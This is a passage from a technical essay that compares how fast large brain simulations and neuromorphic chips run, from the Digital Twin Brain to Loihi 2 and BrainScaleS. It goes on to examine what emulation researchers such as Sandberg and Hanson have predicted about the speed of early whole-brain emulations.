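| 2023 | 14,012 graphics processors, Digital Twin Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point | 1 ms | 7, 15, 30 | 65, 79, 119 |
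| 2023 | One graphics card, cortical microcircuit | 80,000 | 0.3 billion | Point | 0.1 ms | 3 | 0.27 |
| 2025 | 32 graphics processors, macaque visual cortex | 4.1 million | 24 billion | Point | – | – | 15 |
| 2025 | Fugaku, mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | Compartment | – | – | up to 32 |

Figures for the older runs come mostly from a survey by Lu and colleagues, which lists IBM's cat-scale run with 0.887 trillion synapses in the text but 8.87 trillion in a table. The larger figure must be right, because the title of IBM's own paper, cited in *CORTEX* (2024), includes 10^13 synapses. The survey gives a slowdown factor of 643 for each spike per second of average firing rate, or about 12,000 at this network's 19 spikes per second.

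The survey gives a slowdown of 322 for the simulation of a sheet of cortex, but *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model* (Igarashi, Yamaura and Yamazaki, 2019) reports about 350. The same group describes the cerebellum simulation in *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer* (2020). The slowdown of 416 for that simulation comes from the survey alone, so it is the least certain figure in the table.

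A slowdown factor means little without the table's other columns. Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain have had far fewer synapses. Compass, an IBM program that simulates the circuits of a brain-like chip, had about 250 per neuron and the Digital Twin Brain about 560, while estimates for a real brain imply 1,200 to 12,000. Cerebellar models are even easier to run, because most cells in the cerebellum have few synapses. Lu and colleagues put the average at 85 per neuron and list a simulation of a cat-sized cerebellum, with a billion neurons, that took 0.78 seconds to simulate one second of biological time on 1,280 processors.

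Speed also depends on how the network is wired. The 2014 network on the K computer had random connections, so a neuron's targets could be on any node. Igarashi and colleagues' sheet had more than twice as many synapses, yet it ran about seven times faster on fewer nodes. Its neurons connect only to others within 1.3 millimetres, so each node exchanges spikes only with nodes that hold nearby tissue. Better software may explain some of the difference. The model also leaves out the long fibres found in a real cortex.

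### The Digital Twin Brain

Lu and colleagues built the Digital Twin Brain from several kinds of brain scan. They used a structural scan to set the number of neurons in each of the model's 3-millimetre cubes. A scan that tracks water moving along nerve fibres gave them the probability of a connection between any two cubes. They then drew the individual connections at random, using measurements of cat cortex for the arrangement of layers. The model therefore reproduces the main routes through a human brain, but not the individual synapses of any real person.

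Each neuron in the cortex and the structures just beneath it receives 1,000 connections, and each one in the brainstem and cerebellum receives 100. The synapses are conductance-based, with fast and slow excitation and inhibition. Their strengths do not change during a run, so the model cannot learn.

The computer has 3,503 nodes with four graphics processors each. At every one-millisecond step, each graphics processor updates the voltages of about six million neurons and records which ones fired. It passes the list of spikes to the node's ordinary processor, which sends it to other nodes. Meanwhile, the graphics processor adds up the input from its own neurons' spikes. It then has to wait for spikes from elsewhere and add their input to finish the step.

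Simulating one biological second took 65 seconds when neurons fired at an average of 7 spikes per second, 78.8 seconds at 15 and 118.8 seconds at 30. Schons's figure of 1/120th of real speed matches the run at 30 spikes per second. Even 7 spikes per second is several times AI Impacts' best guess for the average firing rate in a human brain.

Lu and colleagues also fitted the model to recordings of brain activity. The model has more than 10 trillion adjustable values, far too many to fit one by one, so they assumed that the values for neurons of the same type in the same place follow the same statistical distribution. They estimated these distributions on a network of 200 million neurons, then drew the values for the full network from them.

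In one test, a volunteer in a scanner rated 18 pleasant scenes. The researchers fed signals from three pairs of the volunteer's brain regions into the model and used activity elsewhere in the model to predict the ratings. After the researchers dropped the first two trials, the predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.655. This is a respectable result for a simulation, but the volunteer's own brain signals drove the model throughout, so it is weak evidence that the model would behave like the volunteer without them.

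### Why it ran slower than its memory allowed

Each graphics processor holds 16 gigabytes and can read a terabyte per second, or its whole memory 62.5 times a second. Reading the whole memory at each of the 1,000 steps in a biological second would take 16 seconds, so bandwidth would limit the simulation to one-sixteenth of real time. The actual run was four times slower than this limit at the lowest firing rate and seven times slower at the highest.

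A program that accessed a synapse only when a spike arrived could run faster. If each delivered spike requires 192 bytes of memory traffic and each neuron update requires 100 bytes, as in the earlier estimates, the minimum slowdown at 7 spikes per second is about 5. The real run was more than 12 times slower than that. Memory bandwidth in the strict sense therefore accounts for at most a quarter of the 65 seconds.

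Lu and colleagues attribute the simulation's slowness to memory access and communication because the arithmetic circuits were mostly idle. Each graphics processor can perform about 9 trillion operations per second, but it performed only 2 to 3 billion per second while adding up the input from spikes, less than 1/3,000 of that capacity. Graphics processors read memory efficiently only when neighbouring threads of a program read neighbouring addresses, but spikes reach scattered neurons.

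The run times at different firing rates suggest that communication and waiting take up much of the run time. From the lowest to the highest rate, the number of spikes rose more than fourfold, but the run time less than doubled. A straight line fitted to the three measurements gives a run time of about 50 seconds at zero spikes, plus roughly two seconds for each additional spike per second. By the estimate above, neuron updates account for less than one of those 50 seconds.

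The rest probably comes from costs that recur at every step: copying data between processors, sending many small messages and waiting for the slowest machine. In a smaller version of the model, the slowest graphics processor took 59% longer over its computing than the average one. Latency could easily matter at this scale as well. The ring exchange discussed in the previous section would take 25 milliseconds among 14,012 processes, and a whole step of the Digital Twin Brain took 65. (The Digital Twin Brain sends its messages directly, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale.)

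### With as many synapses as a human brain

Estimates for the human brain usually range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, or 2 to 21 times as many as the Digital Twin Brain has. Suppose the same graphics processors had enough memory to hold them. At 7 spikes per second, about 15 of the 65 seconds needed to simulate one second depend on spikes. If those 15 grew in proportion to the number of synapses and the other 50 stayed the same, the slowdown would be about 80 for 100 trillion synapses and 360 for 1,000 trillion. At one spike per second, which is more realistic for a human brain, the same method gives about 55 and 95. If the entire run time grew with the number of synapses, the slowdown at 7 spikes per second would be about 140 to 1,400.

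An engineer would more likely add graphics processors, for a total of 29,000 to 293,000. That would add bandwidth too, so each processor would have about as much local work as before, and the effect on speed would depend mainly on communication between processors. Lu and colleagues tried this with 1.5 billion neurons, raising both the number of incoming synapses per neuron and the number of graphics processors from 100 to 1,000. The run time still went up. They think the average could reach 5,000 synapses per neuron if low efficiency is acceptable.

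The published count of 47.8 trillion synapses may be too high. If 69 billion neurons in the cerebellum receive 100 connections each and 17 billion elsewhere receive 1,000 each, the network has 23.9 trillion connections, exactly half the published count. Perhaps the researchers counted the fast and slow forms of each connection separately. If so, a human brain would have 4 to 42 times as many synapses as the model, and the estimates of 80 and 360 would rise to about 110 and 680.

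It is also somewhat unclear what the program stores. Lu and colleagues describe a table that records the source, type and strength of every connection, whereas *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* describes the same system as keeping no information about individual synapses. The graphics processors have a total of 224 terabytes of memory, which is only 4.7 bytes for each of the 47.8 trillion synapses. Identifying the source processor, the source neuron and the type of synapse takes nearly five bytes, even before the connection's strength is recorded. With half as many connections, the table would fit. An emulation would need such a table rather than a statistical description of the connections.

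The 1-millisecond timestep is another generous assumption. If most of the 50 seconds is spent on work repeated at every step, shortening the step to 0.1 milliseconds could push the slowdown towards 500. Exchanging spikes only once per millisecond would avoid part of this increase, provided no connection had a shorter delay.

### More detail, more synapses and real wiring

In November 2025, the University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo announced a simulation of an entire mouse cortex, with 86 connected regions, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The model divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments. According to the project page of Neulite, the program that ran the simulation, the neurons are "perisomatic", meaning that only the region around the cell body has the full set of ion channels. Simulating one second of brain activity took no more than 32 seconds. Anton Arkhipov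 of the Allen Institute, one of the researchers, told GeekWire that simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller.

The researchers achieved this speed by putting very few neurons on each node. Feng and colleagues report that the model ran on 145,728 nodes, or about 62 neurons per node. Arkhipov believes Fugaku could also hold a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons. Each node would then have about 41,000 neurons, and if the run time grew in proportion, the simulation would run about 20,000 times slower than real time.

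Feng and colleagues also give the mouse simulation's estimated speed as 7.3 × 10^15 operations per second, less than 2% of what Fugaku achieves on the dense equations of the TOP500 test. The arithmetic circuits were less busy than one might expect with a compartment model. Communication is a likely reason, since each node held so few neurons.

Arkhipov cautioned that running a brain model on a supercomputer doesn't make the model complete or accurate. The simulated mouse cortex has no plasticity and no neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond), and its sensory input is crude.

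Point-neuron models of similar size run at similar speeds on much smaller computers. *Scalable Construction* reports that a model of macaque visual cortex ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 graphics processors, one for each visual area. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) reports that simulating ten seconds of activity in one human hemisphere, modelled with millions of neurons, took about 200 core-hours on a 768-core machine. If all the cores worked throughout, the run took about 16 minutes, which is roughly 94 times slower than real time.

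CerebroSim, the 2026 simulator on LineShine, has the largest human-sized network so far, with about twice the Digital Twin Brain's published number of synapses. The computing in its main runs took about 2,900 seconds, but Feng and colleagues do not say how much biological time the runs covered, so we cannot calculate the slowdown. The slowdown would be about 290 times if the runs covered ten biological seconds, and about 29 times if they covered a hundred. The reported arithmetic speed was about 1% of the peak for the nodes used.

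CerebroSim's synapses are random and never change, so the program can regenerate them from a seed when a spike arrives. In a test on 144 nodes, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of what the usual layout needs. Feng and colleagues left out plasticity because they thought there was too little biological evidence to set its parameters across a whole brain.

Press reports have overstated the work on JUPITER, a supercomputer at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, wrote that researchers had demonstrated a network there on the scale of the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. In *Scalable Construction*, those numbers are a projection. The largest network the researchers simulated had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, and it ran on 1,024 graphics processors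 of a different computer. For larger sizes, they had four processes build their share of the network without building the rest. This tested whether the network would fit in memory, but it simulated no activity and so gave no measure of speed. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex commented that matching the brain's size does not make a network a simulation of the brain.

Fruit-fly models come closest to emulation in their wiring, which comes from a real fly. *Mechanistic bridges* describes a point-neuron model by Shiu and colleagues with about 100,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, built from a synapse-by-synapse map. Zanichelli and colleagues note that a single graphics processor can simulate an entire nervous system of this size.

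Memory bandwidth is hardly an obstacle to simulating a fly's brain. At eight bytes each, the fly's synapses take up 400 megabytes, which an H100 could read more than 8,000 times a second. Even if a program read every synapse at every 0.1-millisecond step, bandwidth alone would make it only 1.2 times slower than life, because the synapses would fill so little of the H100's memory. With one-millisecond steps, bandwidth would allow it to run about eight times faster than life.

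### When researchers compete on speed

A model of the tissue beneath one square millimetre of cortical surface, with about 80,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, has become the standard speed test for brain simulators. Its neurons have their natural number of connections, which removes a common doubt about small models. Larger models are less densely connected. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) recounts how research groups competed to run the one-square-millimetre model.

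When the model appeared in 2014, simulating one second of biological time took several minutes. By 2018, a cluster of 12 ordinary nodes could do it in 2.5 seconds. In 2022, a single node with 128 processor cores took 0.67 seconds, and two such nodes took 0.53 seconds. A year later, one consumer graphics card took 0.27 seconds, nearly four times faster than real time, and specialised hardware has run the model even faster.

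That graphics card delivered about 3.5 billion spikes to synapses per second of computing. Each processor in the Digital Twin Brain delivered about a tenth as many when the simulated neurons fired at 7 spikes per second, even though it used longer timesteps. The card is newer, its model has simpler synapses, and it did not have to wait for other machines. A human brain with 1,000 trillion synapses, each receiving one spike per second, would need about 280,000 such cards to run in real time, if communication between them took no time.

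Delays also limit how fast the small circuit can run. To run it 100 times faster than life, a computer would have to finish each 0.1-millisecond step in a microsecond. Senk and colleagues point out that a single message takes about 5 microseconds on an older InfiniBand network and 0.5 on a modern one. On a graphics processor, starting each piece of work also takes at least 2.5 microseconds. The fastest program on the graphics card starts four pieces of work per step, so these startup delays alone limit it to about ten times faster than life.

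The benchmark is easier than an emulation in two ways. First, it checks only the statistics of the network's activity, and a program can replace the strengths of all the synapses in a population with one average value without disturbing those statistics. Doing the same in an emulation would destroy the person's memories. Second, the benchmark has no learning. Senk and colleagues expect learning to lengthen run times even for a circuit this small, and they say current simulators still cannot be used to study learning in larger models.

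Learning takes minutes or hours of biological time, which is part of the difficulty. Simulating one hour would take about 16 minutes at the graphics card's speed, nearly three days at the Digital Twin Brain's fastest, and more than three months at the speed of the 2014 run on the K computer.

### Builders usually chose size

The builders of large simulations have mostly used better computers to run bigger networks. IBM's mouse-scale run of 2007 delivered about 5 billion spikes to synapses per second of computing time, and the Digital Twin Brain delivered about 5 trillion, roughly a thousand times as many. But the Digital Twin Brain's network had 950 times as many synapses and seven times the firing rate, so it ran 65 times slower than real time, compared with 10 times slower for IBM's.

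The 2014 run on the K computer was deliberately sized to fill the machine, a method Kunkel and colleagues call "maximum-filling scaling" in *Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers*. They used a model of their program's memory use to predict the largest network that would fit on a given number of nodes, then made trial runs on one node with slightly more or fewer neurons to find the real limit. The K computer's usable memory was about 100 bytes per synapse in the final network. Each synapse took only 16 bytes, or 24 if it could learn, and much of the rest was used to find the right synapses when a spike arrived.

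The researchers had little reason to give up size for speed, because a neuroscientist who wants a few seconds of activity can wait for it. *Supercomputers Ready for Use as Discovery Machines for Neuroscience* (2012), an earlier paper on the same program, treats runs of several minutes as quick enough for practical work. Lu and colleagues also filled their machine, since each graphics processor's memory determined how many neurons it could hold.

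A published slowdown is therefore a poor guide to how fast the same network could run on a larger computer. Timing CerebroSim's whole-brain network only on the fewest nodes that could hold it would have made human-scale simulation look nearly four times slower than necessary.

Machines with nearly full memory may still be the right comparison for the first emulations. If scanning and modelling are ready before any computer has enough memory, the first computer to run an emulation will be nearly full, like the K computer in 2014. If computers have plenty of memory before a usable brain scan exists, the first emulation could be spread across many more machines than it needs, like the mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku.

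## Would hardware built like a brain remove the limit?

Nearly all the simulations above ran on computers that keep most of their memory apart from their processors. A brain doesn't separate the two, and some engineers have copied this in "neuromorphic" chips, which usually place a little memory beside each of many small processors. Several recent AI chips have a similar layout. Memory bandwidth is mostly not a problem on these chips, but they hold so little data that emulating a human brain would take millions of them.

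### Many small memories

A designer can raise the memory pass rate by splitting the memory into thousands of small pieces, each connected to its own processor, so the processors read all the pieces at once.

*Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) used an AI chip of this kind, Graphcore's Bow IPU. The chip has 1,472 small processors, or cores, each with about 640 kilobytes of SRAM. A core can read at least eight bytes per clock cycle. At 1.85 billion cycles per second, that is enough to read its whole memory about 23,000 times a second, compared with 42 for an H100. A core can fetch any item in its memory within six cycles, or about three nanoseconds, so scattered synapses take no longer to fetch than neighbouring ones.

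The drawback is low capacity, because SRAM is bulky and shares the chip with the processors. The whole IPU holds about 0.9 gigabytes, compared with 80 for the H100.

Hala Point, a research machine made of 1,152 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips, goes further in the same direction. Intel gives its total memory bandwidth as 16 petabytes (16,000 terabytes) per second. Each of its 140,544 cores has 128 kilobytes for synapses, according to *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025). That makes about 18 gigabytes in total, less than a quarter of the memory of a single H100, and the machine could read all of it roughly 870,000 times a second.

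SpiNNaker2, a chip from TU Dresden and the University of Manchester, is a partial exception. Its 152 cores have 128 kilobytes of memory each, but *SpiNNaker2* (2024) also describes 2 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM attached to every chip. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) describes memory connections that can carry 6.4 gigabytes per second, enough to read that DRAM about three times a second. If the synapses have to go in the DRAM, SpiNNaker2 has a lower pass rate than an H100. Cremonesi and Schürmann note that memory bandwidth also restricted which kinds of synapse the first SpiNNaker could simulate in real time.

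### What has run on them

The speed test from the previous section, a model of the tissue beneath one square millimetre of cortical surface, allows a direct comparison of several designs. The table gives slowdown factors, so a value below 1 means the simulation ran faster than real time.

| Hardware | Network | Neurons | Synapses | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker, 12 boards | Cortical microcircuit | 77,000 | 300 million | 1 |
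| neuroAIx, 35 reconfigurable chips | Cortical microcircuit | 77,000 | 300 million | 0.05 |
| Graphcore, 4 IPUs | Cortical microcircuit | 77,000 | 300 million | 0.044 |
| Loihi 2, 12 chips | Whole fruit-fly brain | 140,000 | 50 million | 0.28 at 1 spike per second, 1.7 at 10 |
| BrainScaleS-1, one wafer | Reduced cortical microcircuit | 7,712 | 2.4 million | 0.0001 |

The IPU simulation, from October 2026, ran 22.7 times faster than real time, a record for the full-sized model. At that speed, a day of brain activity takes about an hour to simulate. If memory bandwidth had been the only limit, the simulation could have run several hundred times faster than real time. But the chips spent much of their time delivering spikes, and at every step all the cores had to wait for the busiest one. When Schöfmann and colleagues spread the same network over eight chips instead of four, the speed fell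 to 15.6 times faster than real time because communication took longer.

The fruit-fly run is closer to an emulation, since its wiring comes from a real animal. Wang and colleagues found that its speed depended heavily on how active the brain was. When they stimulated about 20 taste neurons and left the rest of the brain quiet, the simulation ran 19 times faster than real time with 0.1-millisecond steps. When every neuron fired ten times a second, it ran 1.7 times slower than real time. Even at that slower speed, the chips used only a few millionths of their share of Hala Point's memory bandwidth, assuming eight bytes for each spike delivered to a connection, so handling the messages is a more likely limit.

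The SpiNNaker machines, by contrast, aim to run at biological speed rather than faster. The first, with just over a million cores, could hold about a billion neurons and a trillion synapses, according to *Neuromorphic hardware for sustainable AI data centers* (2024). Its successor, SpiNNaker2, had 35,000 chips when it went into operation in 2025, according to TU Dresden's *Milestone for energy-efficient AI systems* (2025). Vogginger (2025) said in *The SpiNNaker2 neuromorphic system for large-scale brain simulation and energy-efficient AI* that SpiNNaker2 would simulate up to 5 billion neurons in real time.

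That figure matches the 150,000 neurons per chip that Scholze and colleagues report, with one-millisecond steps. It is a poor guide to brain emulation, however, because a chip holding that many neurons has only about 130 bytes of SRAM for each, and a neuron with 10,000 synapses needs 80,000 bytes. The DRAM would help, but the software for spiking networks does not use it yet.

### Analog circuits

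BrainScaleS, developed at Heidelberg University with partners that include TU Dresden, builds each neuron as an electrical circuit whose voltage follows nearly the same equations as a real neuron's, only much faster. The system therefore doesn't have to fetch the neuron's state from memory or calculate its voltage step by step. Each synapse is also a circuit that stores its own strength, which is about as close as electronics has come to the arrangement in a brain.

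The first version puts 384 chips on a single silicon wafer 20 centimetres across and typically runs 10,000 times faster than biology. Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware*, ran a network on it through a year of biological time in 53 minutes. The speed does not depend on the network's size, as long as the network fits on the hardware.

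Large models are difficult to fit on the wafer. It has about 44 million synapses, so Schmidt and colleagues had to shrink the cortical microcircuit to a tenth of its neurons and less than a hundredth of its synapses. Even this smaller network used only about 5% of the wafer's synapse circuits. Neurons with many inputs have to occupy several neuron circuits, and the wafer's fixed wiring cannot provide every connection in a model.

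### How many chips would a human brain need?

A network of 1,000 trillion synapses at eight bytes each takes up 8,000 terabytes. The table shows how much hardware it would take to hold that network if synapses filled all the available memory. With 100 trillion synapses, every count would be a tenth as large.

| Hardware | Memory per unit | Passes per second | Units needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, HBM | 80 gigabytes | 42 | 100,000 chips |
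| SpiNNaker2, DRAM | 2 gigabytes | 3 | 4 million chips |
| Cerebras WSE-3, SRAM | 44 gigabytes | 480,000 | 180,000 wafers |
| Graphcore Bow IPU, SRAM | 0.9 gigabytes | 23,000 | 8.9 million chips |
| Loihi 2, SRAM | 16 megabytes | 870,000 | 500 million chips |
| BrainScaleS-1, analog | 44 million synapses | – | 23 million wafers |

The Cerebras WSE-3, an AI processor that takes up most of a wafer, comes closest to the H100's count. The comparison favors the WSE-3, because the same wafer could have made dozens of ordinary large chips. BrainScaleS also has an advantage in the table, because each of its synapses stores only one byte, with four bits for the strength and four to help identify the sender.

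In practice, networks fit fewer synapses on each chip. The four IPUs held 75 million synapses each, and at that density a human brain would need 13 million IPUs. Each chip drew about 70 watts during the test, so 13 million would draw nearly a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large power station.

Intel's own figures suggest a much smaller machine. Intel says Hala Point supports 128 billion synapses, so a human brain would need about 7,800 Hala Points. But storing 128 billion synapses in 18 gigabytes leaves only about one bit for each, which is too little to record both a target and a strength. The machine can reach that total only if many synapses share stored data. At full capacity, it also has only about 111 synapses per neuron. Intel says Hala Point could run such a network 20 times faster than a human brain, but also that it "is not intended for neuroscience modeling".

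Wang and colleagues used sharing of this kind to fit the fly's brain onto 12 chips. They first merged all the synapses between the same two neurons, which left 15 million connections. Many of the connections arriving at a neuron had equal strengths, so the program stored each strength once and let several senders use it. This reduced the largest number of stored inputs for any neuron from 10,356 to 165. Such sharing works only if strengths never change, because two synapses that share an entry cannot change separately. A scheme without it needed 20 chips and still had to drop some neurons' inputs.

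Prices are harder to compare, but TU Dresden (2024) bought three machines at about the same time. The SpiNNaker2 machine cost €9 million and was to have 43 terabytes of memory. A cluster of 496 H100s with 47 terabytes of HBM cost €12 million, and a conventional cluster with 323 terabytes of DRAM cost €13 million. SpiNNaker2 therefore cost nearly as much per terabyte as the H100s, and about five times as much as the conventional machine. (At 2 gigabytes per chip, the 35,000 chips now in operation would hold 70 terabytes, which would make it somewhat cheaper.)

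SpiNNaker's designers did not set out to solve a shortage of memory bandwidth. In *A real-time simulation of the human brain*, Furber (2004) estimated that memory for a human brain would cost $100 million at one byte per synapse, and general-purpose processors $1 billion. Specialised circuits looked attractive because they might do the arithmetic far more cheaply. His estimate assumed that each neuron spikes ten times per second. At one spike per second, the processors would have cost no more than the memory, and if each synapse also needed eight bytes, the memory would have cost far more than the processors.

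### Detail, variation, wiring and software

A chip designed around one model of a neuron may be useless if emulation needs a different one. BrainScaleS-1 implements a single type of point neuron, and an older IBM chip, TrueNorth, allowed each neuron only 256 inputs. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unresolved which biological details matter, so anyone designing such a chip today would be guessing. Programmable chips avoid this problem. Changing the neuron model on an IPU takes seconds of recompiling, and SpiNNaker2 runs its neuron models as ordinary software.

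But programmable chips still need enough memory to hold a detailed model. Cremonesi and Schürmann allow 2.9 megabytes per neuron for theirs, so an IPU could hold about 320 neurons, and a human brain would need more than 260 million IPUs. Detailed models also gain less from fast memory.

No two analog circuits are exactly alike, so the same settings produce slightly different neurons in different places on the wafer. Schmidt and colleagues added this variation to a conventional simulation and found that its firing rates were comparable to the wafer's, although the wafer's circuits saturated when neurons fired very fast. The noise in real brains is a weak reason to accept this variation, because noise averages out over time, whereas a badly matched circuit distorts the same neuron in the same direction every time. Calibration reduces the error, but a synapse on the wafer still has only 16 possible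 strengths, compared with the about 26 that Bartol and colleagues inferred for real synapses.

Lost connections are a more serious defect for an emulation. Vogginger and Mayr (2026) explain in *Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System* that a synapse in the model may be left without a suitable circuit on the wafer, either because the hardware lacks the route or because the mapping software failed to find it. Researchers studying average firing rates can compensate by strengthening the remaining synapses, but in an emulated person each missing synapse might have held part of a memory.

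Signals between distant brain regions still have to cross from chip to chip, however close the memory is to the processors. Hala Point's chips can exchange 5 terabytes per second, about 1/3,000 of what they can read from their own memories. Spike messages are small, though, and SpiNNaker2's routers can copy one message to several destinations along a branching route. If 4 million SpiNNaker2 chips held a human brain, each would hold 250 million synapses. If each neuron fired once per second, each chip would receive at most 250 million messages per second, and its six links to neighbouring chips can carry about 375 million. But every chip must also pass on messages meant for others, and a spike travelling between distant regions might cross hundreds of chips. The links between circuit boards are also only a third as fast.

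For analog hardware, delay is the bigger obstacle, because the circuits cannot pause while a message travels. *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system* (Ilmberger and Schemmel, 2025) reports delays below 1.3 microseconds between chips in the same unit of the newer BrainScaleS design. In a system running 1,000 times faster than life, a delay of 1.3 microseconds corresponds to 1.3 milliseconds of biological time, which is acceptable for a long nerve fibre but too slow for many neighbouring neurons. At 10,000 times faster than life, it would be 13 milliseconds, too slow even for many long fibres. An analog emulation of a whole brain would probably have to run far slower than the single wafer does.

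Immature software is the easiest of these objections to answer. When SpiNNaker first ran the cortical microcircuit, in 2018, it ran 20 times slower than real time. A year later, researchers reached real time on the same type of chip by dividing up the work on synapses differently, and Senk and colleagues report that the model now runs in real time as a routine software test. Better software might also use more of a BrainScaleS wafer, but it cannot add synapse circuits to the wafer.

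### Speed in exchange for capacity

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how the emulation uses its memory. If a program can leave synapses alone until a spike arrives, 100,000 H100s have enough bandwidth for real time at one spike per second, even if they fetch far more data than they use. Learning could make the emulation run somewhat slower than real time, but replacing the H100s with 8.9 million IPUs would still be an expensive way to speed it up. If every synapse needs updating every 0.1 milliseconds, running in real time would take 24 million H100s, each with its memory nearly empty. The 8.9 million IPUs have enough bandwidth to run the same program at about twice real time, so on-chip memory could be cheaper for this kind of emulation.

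In both cases, a machine with millions of chips would still have to send spikes between them, so it faces the same latency ceiling as any other computer. Present neuromorphic hardware therefore replaces the bandwidth limit with limits on capacity and cost. If someone could afford enough of it, communication between chips would set the speed.

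## What have emulation researchers predicted about early speeds?

The most detailed studies of whole-brain emulation predict that the first emulated people will think at roughly human speed, if someone builds a large enough computer. The economist Robin Hanson expects emulations to typically run about a thousand times faster than people, and the fastest perhaps a million times faster. The predictions differ mainly because some researchers count only arithmetic, while others also consider memory capacity or the time it takes to move data.

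### Slow simulations, real-time emulations

When Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed brain simulations in 2008, most ran a hundred to a thousand times slower than biology, and only a few came close to real time. They thought even early emulations would probably run close to real time, because they attributed the slowness to research practice rather than any inherent limit. Researchers chose a model that would fill their computer, simulated the few seconds they needed to compare with a biological measurement, and waited as long as their computer centre considered acceptable.

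Two of their examples fit this explanation. One group spent two and a half hours simulating two seconds of activity in 16 very detailed cerebellar neurons and the 244,000 simpler cells that send them signals, which is 4,500 times slower than real time. Another group took 99 minutes to simulate one second of activity in 22 million neurons with six compartments each. Both runs finished within a working day, so the researchers had little reason to speed them up.

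Later work partly supports this. Builders kept choosing size over speed, and in CerebroSim a human-sized network ran nearly four times faster on four times as many nodes. But other programs slowed down when their users added machines, so researchers could not always have run faster even if they had made speed the priority. The fastest human-sized run with a published speed is still 65 times slower than real time.

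The prediction is also hard to reconcile with Sandberg and Bostrom's own forecasts. They considered real-time performance a more serious problem than storage, and listed computing power among the factors most likely to hold emulation back. They expected a million dollars to buy enough memory for a compartment model by 2019. On the more optimistic of their two price trends, it would also buy about 10^18 operations per second by then, but the model needed 10^22. A project that began as soon as it could afford the memory would therefore have produced a mind 10,000 times slower than a human one. With a billion dollars, the mind would have been about ten times slower. On their cautious trend, based on ordinary computers, a million dollars would have produced a mind tens of millions of times slower than a human one.

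The emulation will therefore run in real time only if the project has a very large budget or waits for faster computers. It might well wait, because the last milestone on Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap is an interactive human emulation, and one that needs nearly three hours to hear a one-second sound cannot hold a conversation with people outside. As they point out, a virtual environment could slow down along with the emulation. The emulated person need not notice anything odd in that case, but the people trying to test it would certainly notice the delay.

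They also give a reason to expect early emulations to be slower than later ones. Researchers will not yet know which details they can leave out, so the first emulations may have to include more than they need. Two participants in the 2007 workshop thought that the first emulations might have to model the states or locations of protein complexes, even if mature ones could mostly do without that detail. By Sandberg and Bostrom's figures, that would take at least 100,000 times as much processing as a compartment model.

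### A forecast that assumes real time

Sandberg's (2014) *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* turned the forecast into a probability distribution by generating 100,000 possible futures. Each future has a randomly drawn level of detail centred on detailed electrophysiology, a budget between a million and a billion dollars, its own trend in the price of computing, and its own dates for success in scanning and neuroscience. An emulation arrives when the hardware, the scan and the neuroscience are all ready. Half of the futures that produce an emulation do so before 2064.

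This model assumes real-time speed rather than deriving it, counting the hardware as ready when the budget can buy enough to run one emulation in real time. Sandberg notes that a slower emulation would need proportionally less computing power, so a project that accepted a lower speed might finish earlier. On the price trends in the 2008 report, accepting a thousandfold slowdown would make the hardware affordable 11 to 19 years sooner, as long as memory was not the obstacle.

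Sandberg left memory out of his model because he thought that computers would very likely have enough storage for any given level of detail many years before they had enough processing power. That is reasonable for compartment models, which demand far more of a computer's speed than of its memory, but wrong for an efficient spiking network, for which El Capitan has ample speed but too little memory. Since the model's scenarios centre on detailed electrophysiology, the omission may not shift its arrival dates much, but it matters more for what the model implies about speed.

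Hardware arrived last in 56% of the futures, and the budget then bought exactly one real-time emulation, with nothing left to make it faster. Neuroscience came last in 35% and scanning in 8%, and in those futures computing could become far cheaper than necessary before the neuroscience or scanning was ready. Sandberg calls this surplus "overshoot" and measures it by how many emulations a million dollars would buy. Typical futures had an overshoot below 1,000, but in the extreme tail it reached 10^16, and he was unsure how seriously to take such cases. The shares depend heavily on the data. With an older set of computer prices, hardware came last in only 32% of the successful futures.

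Sandberg suggests that a large overshoot might allow very fast emulations, up to the limit of how finely a computer can divide a brain's work. But his overshoot counts only operations, and a thousand emulations also need a thousand times the memory and bandwidth. If arithmetic became cheap but memory and bandwidth did not, the surplus would allow neither extra copies nor a faster original. A project with a thousand times the hardware might spread one brain across all of it, but the processes would still have to exchange spikes. Even with an efficient method of exchange, latency limits 10,000 processes to about 40 times biological speed when the minimum delay is one millisecond.

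### Two scenarios from 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues reverse Sandberg's order of difficulty, naming memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth, rather than processing power, as the main hardware limits for mammalian brains. They call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" because nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs, so they offer two reference scenarios instead of a forecast.

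The simpler scenario has leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, and synapses whose effect rises and fades along a fixed curve after each spike. In the more complex scenario, each neuron has five compartments with Hodgkin–Huxley ion channels, and each synapse behaves as if it had a limited store of transmitter that runs down with use and then recovers, so its strength varies over a second or so. The basic version of both scenarios is time-driven, with updates typically every 0.1 milliseconds, and assumes 16-bit arithmetic.

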